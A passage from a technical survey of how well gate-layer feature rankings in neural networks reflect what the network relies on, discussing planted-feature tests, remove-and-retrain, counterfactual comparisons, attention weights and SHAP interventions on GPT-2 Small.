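One method in *SelectArena* was worse at rejecting noise than random selection. Schäfer and colleagues suggest this is because it removes redundant features, which are common in real data. Random noise is never redundant, so a method that drops one of the kiosk's two thermometers may select a noise column in its place. The test counts this as a mistake, although the dropped thermometer would have added nothing to the forecast. Gate layers that concentrate on one of several copies of a feature could score lower for the same reason.

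### Recovery and faithfulness

A planted-feature test compares the ranking with the experimenter's formula and not with the trained network, so its verdict can be the opposite of a faithfulness test's:

| Feature | Does the network rely on it? | Gate weight | Recovery test | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | yes | high | correct | yes |
| Planted | no | high | correct | no |
| Planted | no | low | wrong | yes |
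| Decoy | yes | high | wrong | yes |
| Decoy | yes | low | correct | no |

A network that has memorized its training rows relies on decoys, so a high gate weight on a decoy may describe the network accurately. To check whether it does, an experimenter would have to measure each feature's input effect in the same network that supplied the gate weights. Passemiers and colleagues came close with feature ablation, which replaces one input at a time, but they applied it to the plain network and not to the one with CancelOut.

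Recovery supports faithfulness in one situation, when the columns are independent, the rule needs every planted feature, and the network predicts new rows almost perfectly. The network must then rely on the planted features and cannot rely much on the decoys. LassoNet met these conditions on exclusive-or with up to 512 columns, where its AUROC was above 0.9 and its ranking was correct. This is good evidence for LassoNet on that kind of data, but it doesn't apply to a table with two matching thermometers, where we can't tell from accuracy which column the network uses.

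## Retraining and removal tests on real data

Real tabular datasets have no list of planted features, so researchers rely on two indirect tests. They retrain the network and check whether the ranking repeats, or they remove the top-ranked features and check whether the predictions get worse. Suwa and colleagues ran both tests in their study of the FS layer and their own post-hoc version of it.

### Gates fitted to a finished network

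The post-hoc layer goes in front of a frozen network, and training adjusts only the gate weights. Every gate weight starts at 1, so at first the network predicts exactly as before. A ReLU keeps the gates from going negative, and an L1 penalty pulls them towards zero. Suwa and colleagues treat a feature as irrelevant if its weight is zero and important if its weight is positive. The user can remove the layer afterwards to restore the original network.

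But a feature can get a weight of zero even though the original network uses it. Suppose a frozen kiosk network estimates temperature as 0.6 times the hatch reading plus 0.4 times the wall reading, and the two thermometers always agree. Raising the hatch gate from 1 to 1.67 and closing the wall gate gives the same forecasts, because 0.6 × 1.67 ≈ 1. The gate weights then add up to 1.67 instead of 2, so the penalty favours closing the wall gate. The wall thermometer ranks last, although changing its reading alone would change the original network's forecast. The random gates of Chang and colleagues also go in front of a frozen network, but they can't compensate in this way because they never exceed 1.

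### Results on artificial data

| Dataset | Features | Samples | Classes | Folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (exclusive-or) | 50, of which 2 planted | 500 | 2 | 11 |
| SynthA (clusters at the corners of a cube) | 100, of which 30 planted | 3,000 | 2 | 11 |
| Spam emails | 3,000 word counts | 5,172 | 2 | 11 |
| Liver tissue | 22,284 gene measurements | 48 | 2 | 15 |
| Breast tissue | 54,676 gene measurements | 151 | 6 | 15 |

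Suwa and colleagues split the rows of each dataset into 11 or 15 parts, called folds, and trained repeatedly, leaving out a different fold each time, to get 11 or 15 rankings per method. They compared the two layers with integrated gradients and four other post-hoc methods, which they applied to a plain network without gates.

On XOR, every method ranked the two planted features highest in every fold. This can be difficult for standard selectors. When Barbieri, Grisci and Dorn (2023) tested them on an XOR dataset in *Analysis and Comparison of Feature Selection Methods Towards Performance and Stability*, the lasso ranked neither planted feature in its top ten.

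On SynthA, the original FS layer ranked all 30 planted features in its top 30 in every fold. The post-hoc layer found 91% of them, and the other methods found 96% to 99%. The network with the FS layer also predicted best, so the layer's perfect score may be partly due to a better network. When Suwa and colleagues attached the post-hoc layer to TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, it found 97% of the planted features, the same as SHAP.

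### Fifteen rankings of the same genes

The rankings were far less repeatable on the liver data. The table gives averages over pairs of folds. The number of shared genes is calculated from the reported Jaccard index, which is the number of genes on both top-100 lists divided by the number on either. The last column gives the highest average correlation the rankings could have with any fixed causal ranking, given how much they vary between folds.

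| Method | Rank correlation between folds | Genes shared by two top-100 lists | Correlation of the scores themselves | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS layer | 0.017 | about 30 | 0.454 | 0.29 |
| Post-hoc layer | 0.090 | about 64 | 0.832 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.649 | about 42 | 0.739 | 0.82 |
| Feature ablation | 0.649 | about 41 | 0.739 | 0.82 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.599 | about 22 | 0.666 | 0.79 |

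For the FS layer, the ceiling is √[(1 + 14 × 0.017)/15] = 0.29, so its 15 rankings could not have a higher average correlation than that with the true order of the genes' effects on the disease. The rankings disagreed this much even though their training sets were nearly identical. Any two sets shared 13 of their 14 folds, so each contained only about three tissue samples that the other lacked.

The spam rankings follow the same pattern, but it is milder. The rank correlation between folds was 0.157 for the FS layer and 0.312 for the post-hoc layer, compared with 0.553 to 0.741 for the other methods. On the breast data, both layers were unstable on every measure. Suwa and colleagues attribute this to the data having six classes, since a single set of weights can't capture which genes matter for which class.

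Their defence of the low correlations is that most features hardly matter, so most of the list is noise near zero, while the features at the top remain informative. The arithmetic supports them. If two rankings of n features agree on which m features come first but order everything else at random, their rho averages about

3m(n − m)/n²

For XOR, with two planted features out of 50, this gives 0.12, but the actual correlations were near zero even though every method had found the right two. For the liver data, perfect agreement on the top 100 genes would give only 0.013, less than the FS layer's 0.017. The low correlation and low ceiling are therefore almost no evidence about the top of the list, though they do show that the order of the other 22,000 genes is worthless.

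The two layers differ in their top-100 lists, which are a better test of the defence. Two lists from the post-hoc layer share about 64 genes, more than for any other method, where less than one would be expected by chance. Two lists from the original FS layer share about 30, so roughly 70 of its top 100 genes change when three samples are changed. The FS layer also has the lowest correlation between scores, a measure that tiny weights barely affect. The defence therefore holds for the post-hoc layer but only partly for the original. These overlaps don't measure whether the same gene ranked first each time.

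The starting weights may explain some of the difference. If the FS layer starts at 1/n, as designed, each liver gene has an initial weight of 0.000045. Training used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, and Adam's first step changes each weight by about the learning rate, however small the gradient. This step is about 22 times the initial weight, and its direction depends on the network's random starting weights. The post-hoc layer's gates start at 1, so the same step changes each gate by about 0.1%.

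The other methods' higher correlations don't clearly show that their rankings are better, either. Integrated gradients scores grow with an input's distance from the reference value, so a gene with widely varying measurements can rank high in every fold regardless of what the network has learned. On XOR, where every column holds only zeros and ones, the rank correlation of these methods was also near zero.

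Networks can produce stable rankings on easier data. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), SHAP rankings from networks trained with different random seeds had an average correlation of 0.909 on data from elite leagues, compared with 0.990 for random forests. But instability is also common outside gate layers. Caraker and colleagues report unstable importance scores in 68% of 77 public datasets and recommend averaging the scores of many models. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) instead combines the models into one predictor and measures importance on that, which gave more stable rankings on three artificial benchmarks. Gate weights belong to individual networks, so a user who combines models this way would have to measure the features' effects on the combined prediction.

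### Well-separated classes in a plot

Suwa and colleagues also judge the rankings by how well they separate the classes in a weighted t-SNE plot. *Assessing feature scorer results on high-dimensional datasets with t-SNE* (Grisci, Inostroza-Ponta and Dorn, 2025) presents this method as a way to inspect importance scores when the true importances are unknown. Ordinary t-SNE plots rows with thousands of features as points on a plane, keeping neighbours together as far as possible. The weighted version first scales each feature by its importance, so highly ranked features have more influence on which rows count as neighbours.

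The silhouette score measures how well the classes are separated. For each point, it takes the average distance to the nearest other class, subtracts the average distance to the point's own class, and divides by the larger of the two. A score of 1 means the classes are tight and far apart, and 0 means they touch. On the liver data, the post-hoc layer scored 0.67 and the FS layer 0.57, while the other methods scored between 0.17 and 0.20.

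With 22,284 genes and 48 samples, even meaningless genes can separate the classes by chance. If every gene were random noise and the samples were split evenly between two classes, about 22 genes would still differ between the classes at the 0.1% significance level. A ranking that gave all its weight to those 22 would have a silhouette score of about 0.2 on the samples used to choose them, roughly the score of integrated gradients. The layers also predicted only slightly better than the plain network on held-out liver samples. Accuracy was 82.7% with the post-hoc layer and 84.0% with the FS layer, compared with 80.0% for the plain network. With about five test samples per fold, this is a gain of two or three correct predictions out of 75.

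The TabPFN experiment shows that the silhouette score does not measure how well a method finds the right features. The post-hoc layer and SHAP found the same share of planted features, but their silhouette scores were 0.32 and 0.19, respectively.

A t-SNE plot can exaggerate the separation between groups. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2026) prove that for any dataset with well-separated groups, there is another with almost no separation that has exactly the same t-SNE plots. This is because adding the same constant to every squared distance between points doesn't change the plots, but it can make the groups much closer together relative to the distances within them.

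A feature can separate two classes without causing the difference between them. For example, a gene that a tumour activates can distinguish sick from healthy tissue without having contributed to the disease.

### Removing features from a trained network

A removal test comes closer to measuring what the network relies on. Suwa and colleagues set the top-ranked features to zero in the plain network and recorded how much its predictions worsened. Performance fell sharply after they removed the top two features on XOR, the top 30 on SynthA and the top 2,000 on spam, and the drop was about the same for all the methods. The spam result is weak evidence because deleting two thirds of the words would probably damage the predictions in any order, and they report no random ranking for comparison. They did not run the test on the gene data, where the methods differed most in stability.

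A more general objection to removal tests is that a row with its top features blanked out is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail because the row is unfamiliar, not because the missing features were important. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this problem on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A standard image network classified 76.68% of the intact test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the useful information.

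They therefore propose remove and retrain (ROAR), which works as follows:

1. Rank the features with the method under test.
2. Replace the top 10%, say, with an uninformative value in both the training and the test data.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered data, five times to even out chance, and measure their accuracy.
4. Repeat with larger shares, and compare the results with those for a random ranking.

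Removing the features that a good ranking places highest should make accuracy fall faster than removing features at random. On three image collections, integrated gradients and two other common methods did no better than random after retraining, although all three methods had looked effective without it.

### Why retraining changes the question

ROAR tests newly trained networks rather than the one the ranking describes. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR reveals more about which features are important in the dataset, whereas removal without retraining measures one particular model.

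Hooker and colleagues illustrate the difference with an artificial example that has 16 features, only four of which carry a signal about the outcome. They test the worst possible ranking, which puts the other 12 on top. Without retraining, accuracy drops quickly as they remove those 12. With ROAR, it holds steady until they start removing the four informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining made a bad ranking look good.

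That test did, however, give the right result for the trained model. All 16 features also contain a shared disturbance about ten times as large as the signal. A linear model fitted to these data uses the 12 features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four, so its predictions fail when the 12 are removed. A retrained model does not need them, because the four informative features contain the disturbance in different proportions and the model can combine them to cancel it.

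A gate layer can fail ROAR in the same way when two thermometers match. If it correctly gives all the weight to the hatch thermometer, a network retrained without the hatch column can still use the wall thermometer, so the high weight is scored as a mistake. Hooker and colleagues foresaw this for models that select their own features. They advise masking the inputs that the model doesn't use before retraining, which here would mean deleting the wall column first.

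A better ROAR score doesn't always mean that a ranking contains more information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* with an example of two coin tosses and an outcome that always equals the first. One explanation method correctly identifies whichever coin a model relies on, while another always picks the first coin, regardless of the model. Removing the first coin always destroys all information about the outcome, so the second method scores better even though its output contains no information about the model. On real images, blurring the importance maps improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The coin example applies directly to tabular data, although blurring does not, because tables have no neighbouring pixels.

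Neither kind of removal test can identify causes of the outcome. For the broken till, where the owner estimated sales from warmth and the tub count, the expected squared errors are:

| | Same rule, column set to its average | New rule fitted without the column |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Warmth removed | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Tub count removed | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The tub count ranks first in both tests, although it has no effect on sales.

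### Fewer features for a search engine

A second test on real data involves search engines, which often score each document from hundreds of features that take time to calculate. Lyu, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?*, compared seven feature-selection methods on three public datasets. One of them, G-L2X, is their modification of L2X. It uses the same selection weights for every document, which makes it a gate layer.

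The table shows results for the two larger datasets, averaged over five training runs. The score, NDCG, measures how close the first ten results come to the ideal order, which would get 100.

| Method | Selection | Web30k: features used | Web30k: score | Yahoo: features used | Yahoo: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | none | 136 | 47.7 | 699 | 76.9 |
| TabNet | per document | 8 | 49.2 | 6 | 77.7 |
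| G-L2X | fixed | 13 | 44.4 | 6 | 74.0 |
| LassoNet | fixed | 8 | 42.1 | 12 | 72.4 |
| L2X | per document | 13 | 39.7 | 6 | 73.2 |
| Concrete selector | fixed | 13 | 36.6 | 6 | 69.5 |
| INVASE | per document | 0 | 22.1 | 0 | 57.8 |

INVASE selected no features, so its scores show what a network achieves without any. With six of Yahoo's 699 features, G-L2X keeps 96% of the plain network's score, but only 85% of the plain network's improvement over having no features. Keeping that much with six features still supports the conclusion that these datasets are highly redundant. TabNet's results are weaker support, because its masks can carry information about a document beyond the selected values.

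In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues hid all but a fixed set of top-ranked features from the trained networks, without retraining them. Methods that select features separately for each document, including TabNet, lost their advantage because their selectors need to see all of a document's features. LassoNet matched the plain network with less than 40% of the features, and G-L2X did better than LassoNet when less than 30% remained. The objection about unfamiliar inputs is weaker here because a network trained behind a fixed selection has already learned to work without most of the discarded features.

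This is good evidence that engineers can use a fixed ranking to decide which features to stop computing. It is much weaker evidence about the order of the features that remain, because the tests remove features in groups. Lyu and colleagues report how much the scores varied over the five runs, but not whether the runs selected the same features. Because the features are so redundant, two runs could end up with quite different features and order the search results equally well.

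## Direct comparisons with interventions and counterfactuals

Removal tests evaluate a ranking by how much accuracy the network loses. A more direct test is to change the inputs, rank the features by their effect on the output, and correlate that ranking with the same network's gate weights. Figueroa Barraza does this in his doctoral thesis, using counterfactuals that the network itself generates.

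### A gate layer beside a counterfactual generator

The generator comes from SCF-Net, the second of the thesis's three designs. A classifier diagnoses the state of a machine from its sensor readings. A second network receives the same readings, a requested diagnosis and some random numbers, and outputs altered readings that should lead the classifier to that diagnosis. The two train together to minimize

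loss = classification error + Σᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / MADᵢ + number of features changed + error in reaching the requested class

Here x is the original row, x′ is the altered one, and MADᵢ is the median absolute deviation of feature i, a measure of how much it normally varies. DiCE runs a new search for every row, while a trained SCF-Net needs only one pass. On the gas plant data, SCF-Net took about 0.05 milliseconds per counterfactual, and two search methods each took about half a second.

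Figueroa Barraza's counterfactuals change few features, which he credits to the count of changed features, but the distance term and a later clean-up step are more likely causes. As written, the count can't limit the changes because, as he notes, a network's continuous outputs almost never match the original values exactly. The count therefore stays at the total number of features and provides no gradient for training. The clean-up step restores the original value of every feature that has changed by less than a threshold, which he sets as high as possible without erasing any counterfactual completely. The final counterfactuals change an average of 3.3 out of 13 features for a water injection pump and 2.4 out of nine for the gas plant.

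The third design, FS-SCF, puts the FS layer in front of the classifier. It also multiplies each feature's part of the distance term by the feature's gate weight, so changing a highly weighted feature adds more to that term. Its accuracy was 97.9% on the pump and 92.7% on the plant, compared with 98.2% and 92.4% for plain networks.

Figueroa Barraza builds the second ranking by generating a counterfactual for each test row and every other class. A feature counts as necessary if its new value still changes the class when all the other features return to their original values. It counts as sufficient if restoring that feature alone stops the counterfactual from changing the class. Averaging these results over the test set gives each feature a necessity score and a sufficiency score.

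We can try this on the day at the kiosk when warmth was 1 and the tub count was 3, so the estimate was 2 and the owner ordered a second delivery. Suppose the generator lowers warmth to 0 and the tub count to 0.5, for an estimate of 0.25. Changing only the tub count gives 0.75, below the owner's threshold of 1, so the tub count is necessary. Restoring the tub count while leaving warmth at 0 gives 1.5, above the threshold, so the tub count is also sufficient. Warmth is neither necessary nor sufficient. But if the generator had instead lowered warmth to −2 and left the tub count alone, warmth would be both necessary and sufficient, and the tub count would be neither. The scores therefore depend on which changes the generator proposes. The method of Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues, on which Figueroa Barraza bases his scores, avoids some of this dependence by running a separate search for each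 feature.

The table gives Spearman's rho between the gate ranking and each counterfactual ranking.

| Features ranked by how often they are | Pump, 13 features | Gas plant, 9 features |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Sufficient | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Necessary or sufficient | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Necessary and sufficient | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Figueroa Barraza concludes that the FS layer in this design tends to give more weight to features that are necessary for the output. All the correlations are statistically significant at the 5% level except the last one for the plant.

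### How far to trust the correlations

The formula for rho printed in the thesis does not subtract the average rank. Used as printed, it would give two unrelated rankings of nine features an average score of 0.79, slightly higher than the plant's scores. The omission is probably a misprint, because the pump's p-values are about what the standard test gives for correlations of this size.

The figures also look like averages over several training runs. For the plant, sufficiency has both a higher correlation and a slightly higher p-value than necessity, which cannot happen in two standard tests with nine features each. The tables don't report the spread across runs. For a single run, a correlation of 0.77 across nine features has an approximate 95% interval from 0.2 to 0.95, so the plant result is compatible with anything from weak to nearly perfect agreement. The pump's correlation of 0.83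 has an interval from about 0.5 to 0.95.

Most of the ranked features hardly matter. In each of the two pump runs that Figueroa Barraza shows in detail, the sensor VT-303D is necessary for about 70% of the counterfactuals and TIT-306D for about 30%, while none of the other 11 features exceeds 6.3%. Of the 78 pairs of features, 55 contain only those 11, so the order of minor features strongly influences rho.

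The minor features' scores are partly an artefact, as the lowest necessity scores are close to the network's error rate. In the two pump runs they are 2.07% and 1.97%, and the average error rate is 2.08%. In the two plant runs they are 7.5% and 7.2%, and the error rate is 7.3%. This is probably because a misclassified row already has a different class from the recorded one, so the method counts every feature in that row as necessary, including those the counterfactual doesn't change. This would also explain why the set of all nine plant features is the third most common minimal explanation in both runs. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking, but it hides how close many of them would otherwise be to zero. In the first plant run, the six lowest scores differ by at most five of the 1,183 test rows.

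Ties among the causal scores lower some of the correlations, regardless of the gate weights. In the same run, five of the nine features are never sufficient, and six are never or almost never both necessary and sufficient. Even a perfect gate ranking without ties could therefore reach a rho of only 0.91 for sufficiency and 0.84 for combined necessity and sufficiency. For this reason, Figueroa Barraza treats the rankings by necessity and by "necessity or sufficiency" as more informative.

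The two plant runs differ in a way the averages don't show. The table gives the share of counterfactuals for which each measurement was necessary.

| Measurement | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Amine temperature at the reboiler | 82.7% | 17.3% |
| Temperature of the untreated gas | 10.9% | 79.9% |
| Temperature of the amine | 12.3% | 13.5% |
| Pressure in the contactor | 8.0% | 11.3% |
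| Other five measurements | 7.5% to 7.8% | 7.2% to 7.3% |

In the first run, the gate layer and all four counterfactual rankings put the reboiler temperature first. In the second, all four counterfactual rankings put the gas temperature first, but the gate layer put another feature first. Someone who read only the top gate weight would have missed the gas temperature, which could by itself change the diagnosis in about four out of five cases. Rho can be high despite such a miss. For example, if the gas temperature had ranked third by gate weight and the other features had kept their order, rho would still have been 0.95.

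The networks from the two runs predict about equally well, but each relies mainly on a different measurement, so an accurate gate ranking should differ between them. Figueroa Barraza describes this as the Rashomon effect and suggests that the small dataset contributes to it, since the two runs agree much better on the larger pump dataset.

Another problem is that the two rankings influence each other during training. Changing a highly weighted feature is penalised more, which pushes the generator to avoid the features the gate layer favours. This would lower their necessity scores and weaken the agreement. Unless training treats the gate weights as constants in this term, the penalty also pushes down the gate weights of features that the counterfactuals change a lot. The last term of the loss may have the opposite effect, because the altered rows pass through the same gates, and raising a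 feature's gate weight makes a change in that feature more effective. The thesis does not separate these effects, and its correlations may not hold for a gate layer trained without a generator. A cleaner test would train the gated network alone, freeze it, and then measure the effects of its inputs.

The counterfactuals may also not resemble real data. Figueroa Barraza measures realism by the error of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct real data. Adding the FS layer to SCF-Net made this error about eight times as large for the pump and three times as large for the plant. He considers the measure weak because it ignores differences between classes, and he attributes the plant's result to a shortage of faulty examples. On a second measure, which compares reconstructions by autoencoders trained on each class, the plant's counterfactuals improved and the pump's hardly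 changed.

Figueroa Barraza calls the four counterfactual rankings "causality-based", but they describe how the network responds to typed-in values. He acknowledges that ordinary machine learning finds only associations. For the first plant run, he cites published work in which a hotter reboiler removes more carbon dioxide, and takes this as a sign that the network isn't relying on a misleading feature. That makes the first ranking plausible, but it doesn't show that the features' effects on the outcome follow the same order. The second network predicts about as well while relying mainly on the gas temperature.

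### Attention weights

Attention weights have attracted a much larger debate. A typical text classifier with attention turns each word into a list of numbers, multiplies each list by the word's attention weight and adds up the results. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace measured the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between these weights and the same network's gradient for each word, and between the weights and the change in output when they left each word out. The correlations were often weak in recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information along. They also searched for alternative attention weights and often found very different ones that gave almost the same prediction.

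In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith set attention weights to zero in trained text classifiers and recorded how the predictions changed. Zeroing higher weights tended to have larger effects, but a ranking based on gradients often predicted those effects better than the size of the weights did.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that replacing the attention weights separately for each text, while freezing the rest of the network, does not produce a model that anyone could have trained. They trained whole adversarial networks to match the original predictions while using different attention weights. They also gave both sets of weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately, and the original weights helped it more than the adversarial ones. On some datasets, a network with equal weights for every word did about as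 well as one with trained attention, so those datasets provide little evidence about attention. The reply weakens the claim that attention weights are arbitrary, but doesn't establish that their ranking matches the words' effects on predictions.

Only part of this debate applies to gate layers. In a recurrent network, each word's representation already contains information about neighbouring words, so a high attention weight may reflect another word. Gates avoid this problem because they multiply the raw inputs before any mixing. But the objection that different weights can give the same output is stronger for gates. Rescaling a gate and adjusting the weights after it to compensate gives a complete network with the same output for every row, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to changing weights case by case does not apply. Any defence of the gate ranking therefore depends on which of these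 equivalent networks training tends to produce.

### Training the weights to match a measurement

Ordinary training gives attention weights no reason to match importance. Schwab, Miladinovic and Karlen (2018), in *Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts*, therefore add a reason to the loss. Their design, the attentive mixture of experts (AME), gives each feature its own small network, called an expert. Gating networks then give each expert an attention weight aᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The prediction is

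y = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₙcₙ

where cᵢ is the output of the expert for feature i. During training, one auxiliary predictor makes forecasts from all the experts' hidden values, and n others each leave out one expert. The target for a feature's attention weight is its share of the total reduction in error:

target for feature i = (error without i − error with all) / sum of these reductions over all features

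The training loss combines the usual prediction loss with the distance between the attention weights and their targets, and a setting α controls the balance. The method needs only one auxiliary predictor per feature, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of features, while an exact Shapley calculation has to consider every subset of them. In Schwab and colleagues' comparison, LIME took 100 to 1,000 times as long as an AME, and SHAP took more than 1,000 times as long.

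The term "Granger-causal" comes from the economist Clive Granger, who proposed in 1969 that one variable causes another if adding it to all other available information improves predictions of the other. He devised this definition for time series, in which the cause must come first. An ordinary table has no time order, so an AME's target there measures whether a feature is needed for accuracy.

In the broken till example, including warmth reduced the expected squared error by 0.17 and including the tub count reduced it by 0.50, so the targets are 25% for warmth and 75% for the tub count. (AMEs use absolute error for regression, which would change the shares only slightly.) An AME that matched its targets perfectly would give three quarters of its attention to the tub count, which is a consequence of sales rather than a cause.

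Duplicate features, by contrast, get no credit. Leaving out either of the kiosk's two thermometers doesn't increase the error, so both have a target of zero even if the forecast depends heavily on temperature. If either staircase switch is left out, the lamp becomes unpredictable, so each switch gets half the attention. Schwab and colleagues cite this equal credit for combined features as an advantage.

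The formula also has a problem on single rows, where leaving a feature out can reduce the error by chance. If including one feature lowers the error by 0.3 and including the other raises it by 0.1, the targets are 150% and −50%, which no set of attention weights can match.

Schwab and colleagues argue that attention weights can safely represent importance because each expert receives only one feature, and because an expert's contribution can grow only if its attention weight grows. Neither reason holds in general. An expert's output has no fixed scale, so a weight of 0.1 on an output of 50 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on an output of 10. The gating networks also receive the hidden values of all the experts, so the wall thermometer could change the weight on price, and with it the forecast, even if its own attention weight were close to zero.

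Schwab and colleagues propose judging explanations by the distance between the attention weights and their targets on new data. This distance measures how well the weights have learned their targets. But the targets come from the auxiliary predictors, so even a distance of zero doesn't mean that the weights match how the inputs affect the network that makes the prediction. To test the effects on the prediction separately, they masked the 10% of pixels that each method ranked highest in 100 images of handwritten eights, and measured how far this moved the classifier towards a three. They report that AMEs compared favourably with LIME and SHAP.

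The FS layer has no term of this kind. A designer could add a target based on measured input effects, but a user who has already measured those effects can rank the features by them directly.

### SHAP scores and changes inside a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed tested post-hoc scores in the same way, comparing SHAP and other scores with interventions on features inside GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, which represents the model's internal values at one layer as 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to recognize positive and negative film reviews from these features. One probe was linear and the other had a hidden layer of 32 units.

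For the main comparison, they kept 116 features. They increased each one in turn at the last position of the text and recorded how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the size of this change. The intervals are approximate and are calculated from the correlation and the number of features.

| Score | Probe | Correlation with size of effect | Approximate 95% interval |
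|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | linear | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.42 |
| SHAP | hidden layer | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | hidden layer | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.44 |
| Gradient times input | hidden layer | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Norm of first-layer weights | hidden layer | −0.01 | −0.19 to 0.17 |

After correction for multiple tests, the SHAP and integrated gradients results remain significant and the other two do not. On the hidden-layer probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than with the measured effects. Agreement with SHAP therefore does not show that a gate ranking matches causal influence.

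SHAP explains the probe, while the interventions measure GPT-2's response, so the weak correlations are not clear evidence against SHAP. If the probe recognizes a positive review from a feature that GPT-2 hardly uses to choose its next word, SHAP can be right about the probe and still disagree with the measured effect. A gate layer would allow a better comparison because the weights and the response would come from the same network.

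The last row of the table is the most relevant to gate layers, because the norm of a feature's first-layer weights is its first-layer strength in a network without gates. The norm had no visible relation to the effects in GPT-2, and its correlation with SHAP and the two gradient methods was at most 0.04, although all of them describe the same probe. The norm does not reflect how strongly or how often a feature is active, which probably explains part of the gap. Even so, the result supports the mathematical argument that strength limits influence but does not measure it.

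In a second experiment, on 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed set features to zero one at a time. They compared SHAP scores calculated for each sentence with a single set of scores averaged over many sentences. Many features with high average scores were inactive in a given sentence, so setting them to zero changed nothing. This initially made the individual scores seem far better. The table gives the average correlations for active features only.

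| What the scores should match | Probe | Individual scores | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect | linear | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Size of the effect | hidden layer | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Direction of the effect | linear | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Direction of the effect | hidden layer | 0.09 | −0.44 |

The averaged ranking predicted the size of an effect at least as well as the individual rankings did. This is mildly encouraging for gate layers, which produce one ranking and no directions. But the candidates came from the top 20 of either list, so a feature that scored low on one list usually scored high on the other, which can distort both correlations.

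Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. In one set they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, and in another they deleted the only sentiment word. They then tested whether the scores could pick out the features whose activity had changed. The scores did this fairly well for additions, with an AUROC of 0.79, but barely better than guessing for deletions, with an AUROC of 0.52 (guessing gives 0.5).

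An intervention can also mislead if someone searches for one that works. Sutter and colleagues describe a language model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. A search over combinations of internal values can combine this neuron with the values that control whether the next verb is singular or plural. Changing the combination then changes the verb, as if the model used gender to choose it. Input columns avoid this problem because they are defined before the test begins. A trained counterfactual generator is closer to such a search, since training rewards it for any change that flips the class.

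### When two good tests disagree

Shanklin and colleagues divide a test of faithfulness into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result in each comparison, and how to combine the results. Their analysis covers explanations of single predictions, but a causal test of a whole ranking requires the same choices.

One criterion they examine, infidelity, treats the scores as predictions. It multiplies each score by the change in its feature, adds up the products, and takes the average squared gap between this sum and the actual change in the output. Another, comprehensiveness, deletes the top features and measures how far the output falls. Suppose removing price lowers a kiosk forecast by 2 and removing sunshine lowers it by 1, and consider two explanations:

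| | Score for price | Score for sunshine | Infidelity (lower is better) | Drop after deleting the top feature (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.305 | 1 |
| Explanation B | 6 | 3 | 10 | 2 |

If explanation A has scores of roughly the right size in the wrong order, and explanation B has the right order but scores three times too large, A does better on infidelity and B does better on comprehensiveness. A criterion based on order suits gate weights better than infidelity does. Gate weights have no natural unit and aren't meant to predict changes in the output, so infidelity would penalize them for lacking accurate sizes, which their users don't need.

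Shanklin and colleagues argue that the intended use of an explanation has to justify such choices. Their main example is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse someone credit, stating the principal reasons. They find that the law and the purpose of the notice settle some choices in one bank's proposed method but leave others open.

Figueroa Barraza's second plant run presents a similar choice. The gate ranking had a higher RQS than any of the counterfactual rankings, mainly because the network predicted better using the gate ranking's first few features. But the counterfactuals showed that gas temperature could change far more diagnoses than any other measurement, and the gate layer did not rank it first. An engineer deciding which sensors to keep therefore has a reason to prefer the gate ranking, but finding out which faulty sensor could trigger a false alarm requires the counterfactual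 results.

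## How people misread the rankings, and what to check first

People with a ranked list of sensors usually want to act on it. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues suggest that identifying an irrelevant variable at the gas plant could lead the operators to stop monitoring equipment that doesn't need it. A low gate weight is weak grounds for that decision, even if the network predicts well.

The temperature difference between the gas and the amine ranked last, and the network can calculate it from two other columns. That is a good reason to delete the column from the model, but not to remove an instrument. Suppose the plant measures the difference separately, and the gas is at 40 degrees, the amine is at 46, and the difference reads −6. If the amine thermometer drifts to 49, the two temperatures imply a difference of −9 while the separate reading stays at −6, so an operator can see that something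 is wrong. Without the separate reading, the drift would still change the forecast, but nobody would have a reason to distrust it.

The engineer needs to remove redundant columns one at a time, retraining the network and ranking the features again after each removal, because removing one column may leave another as the only source of the information they shared.

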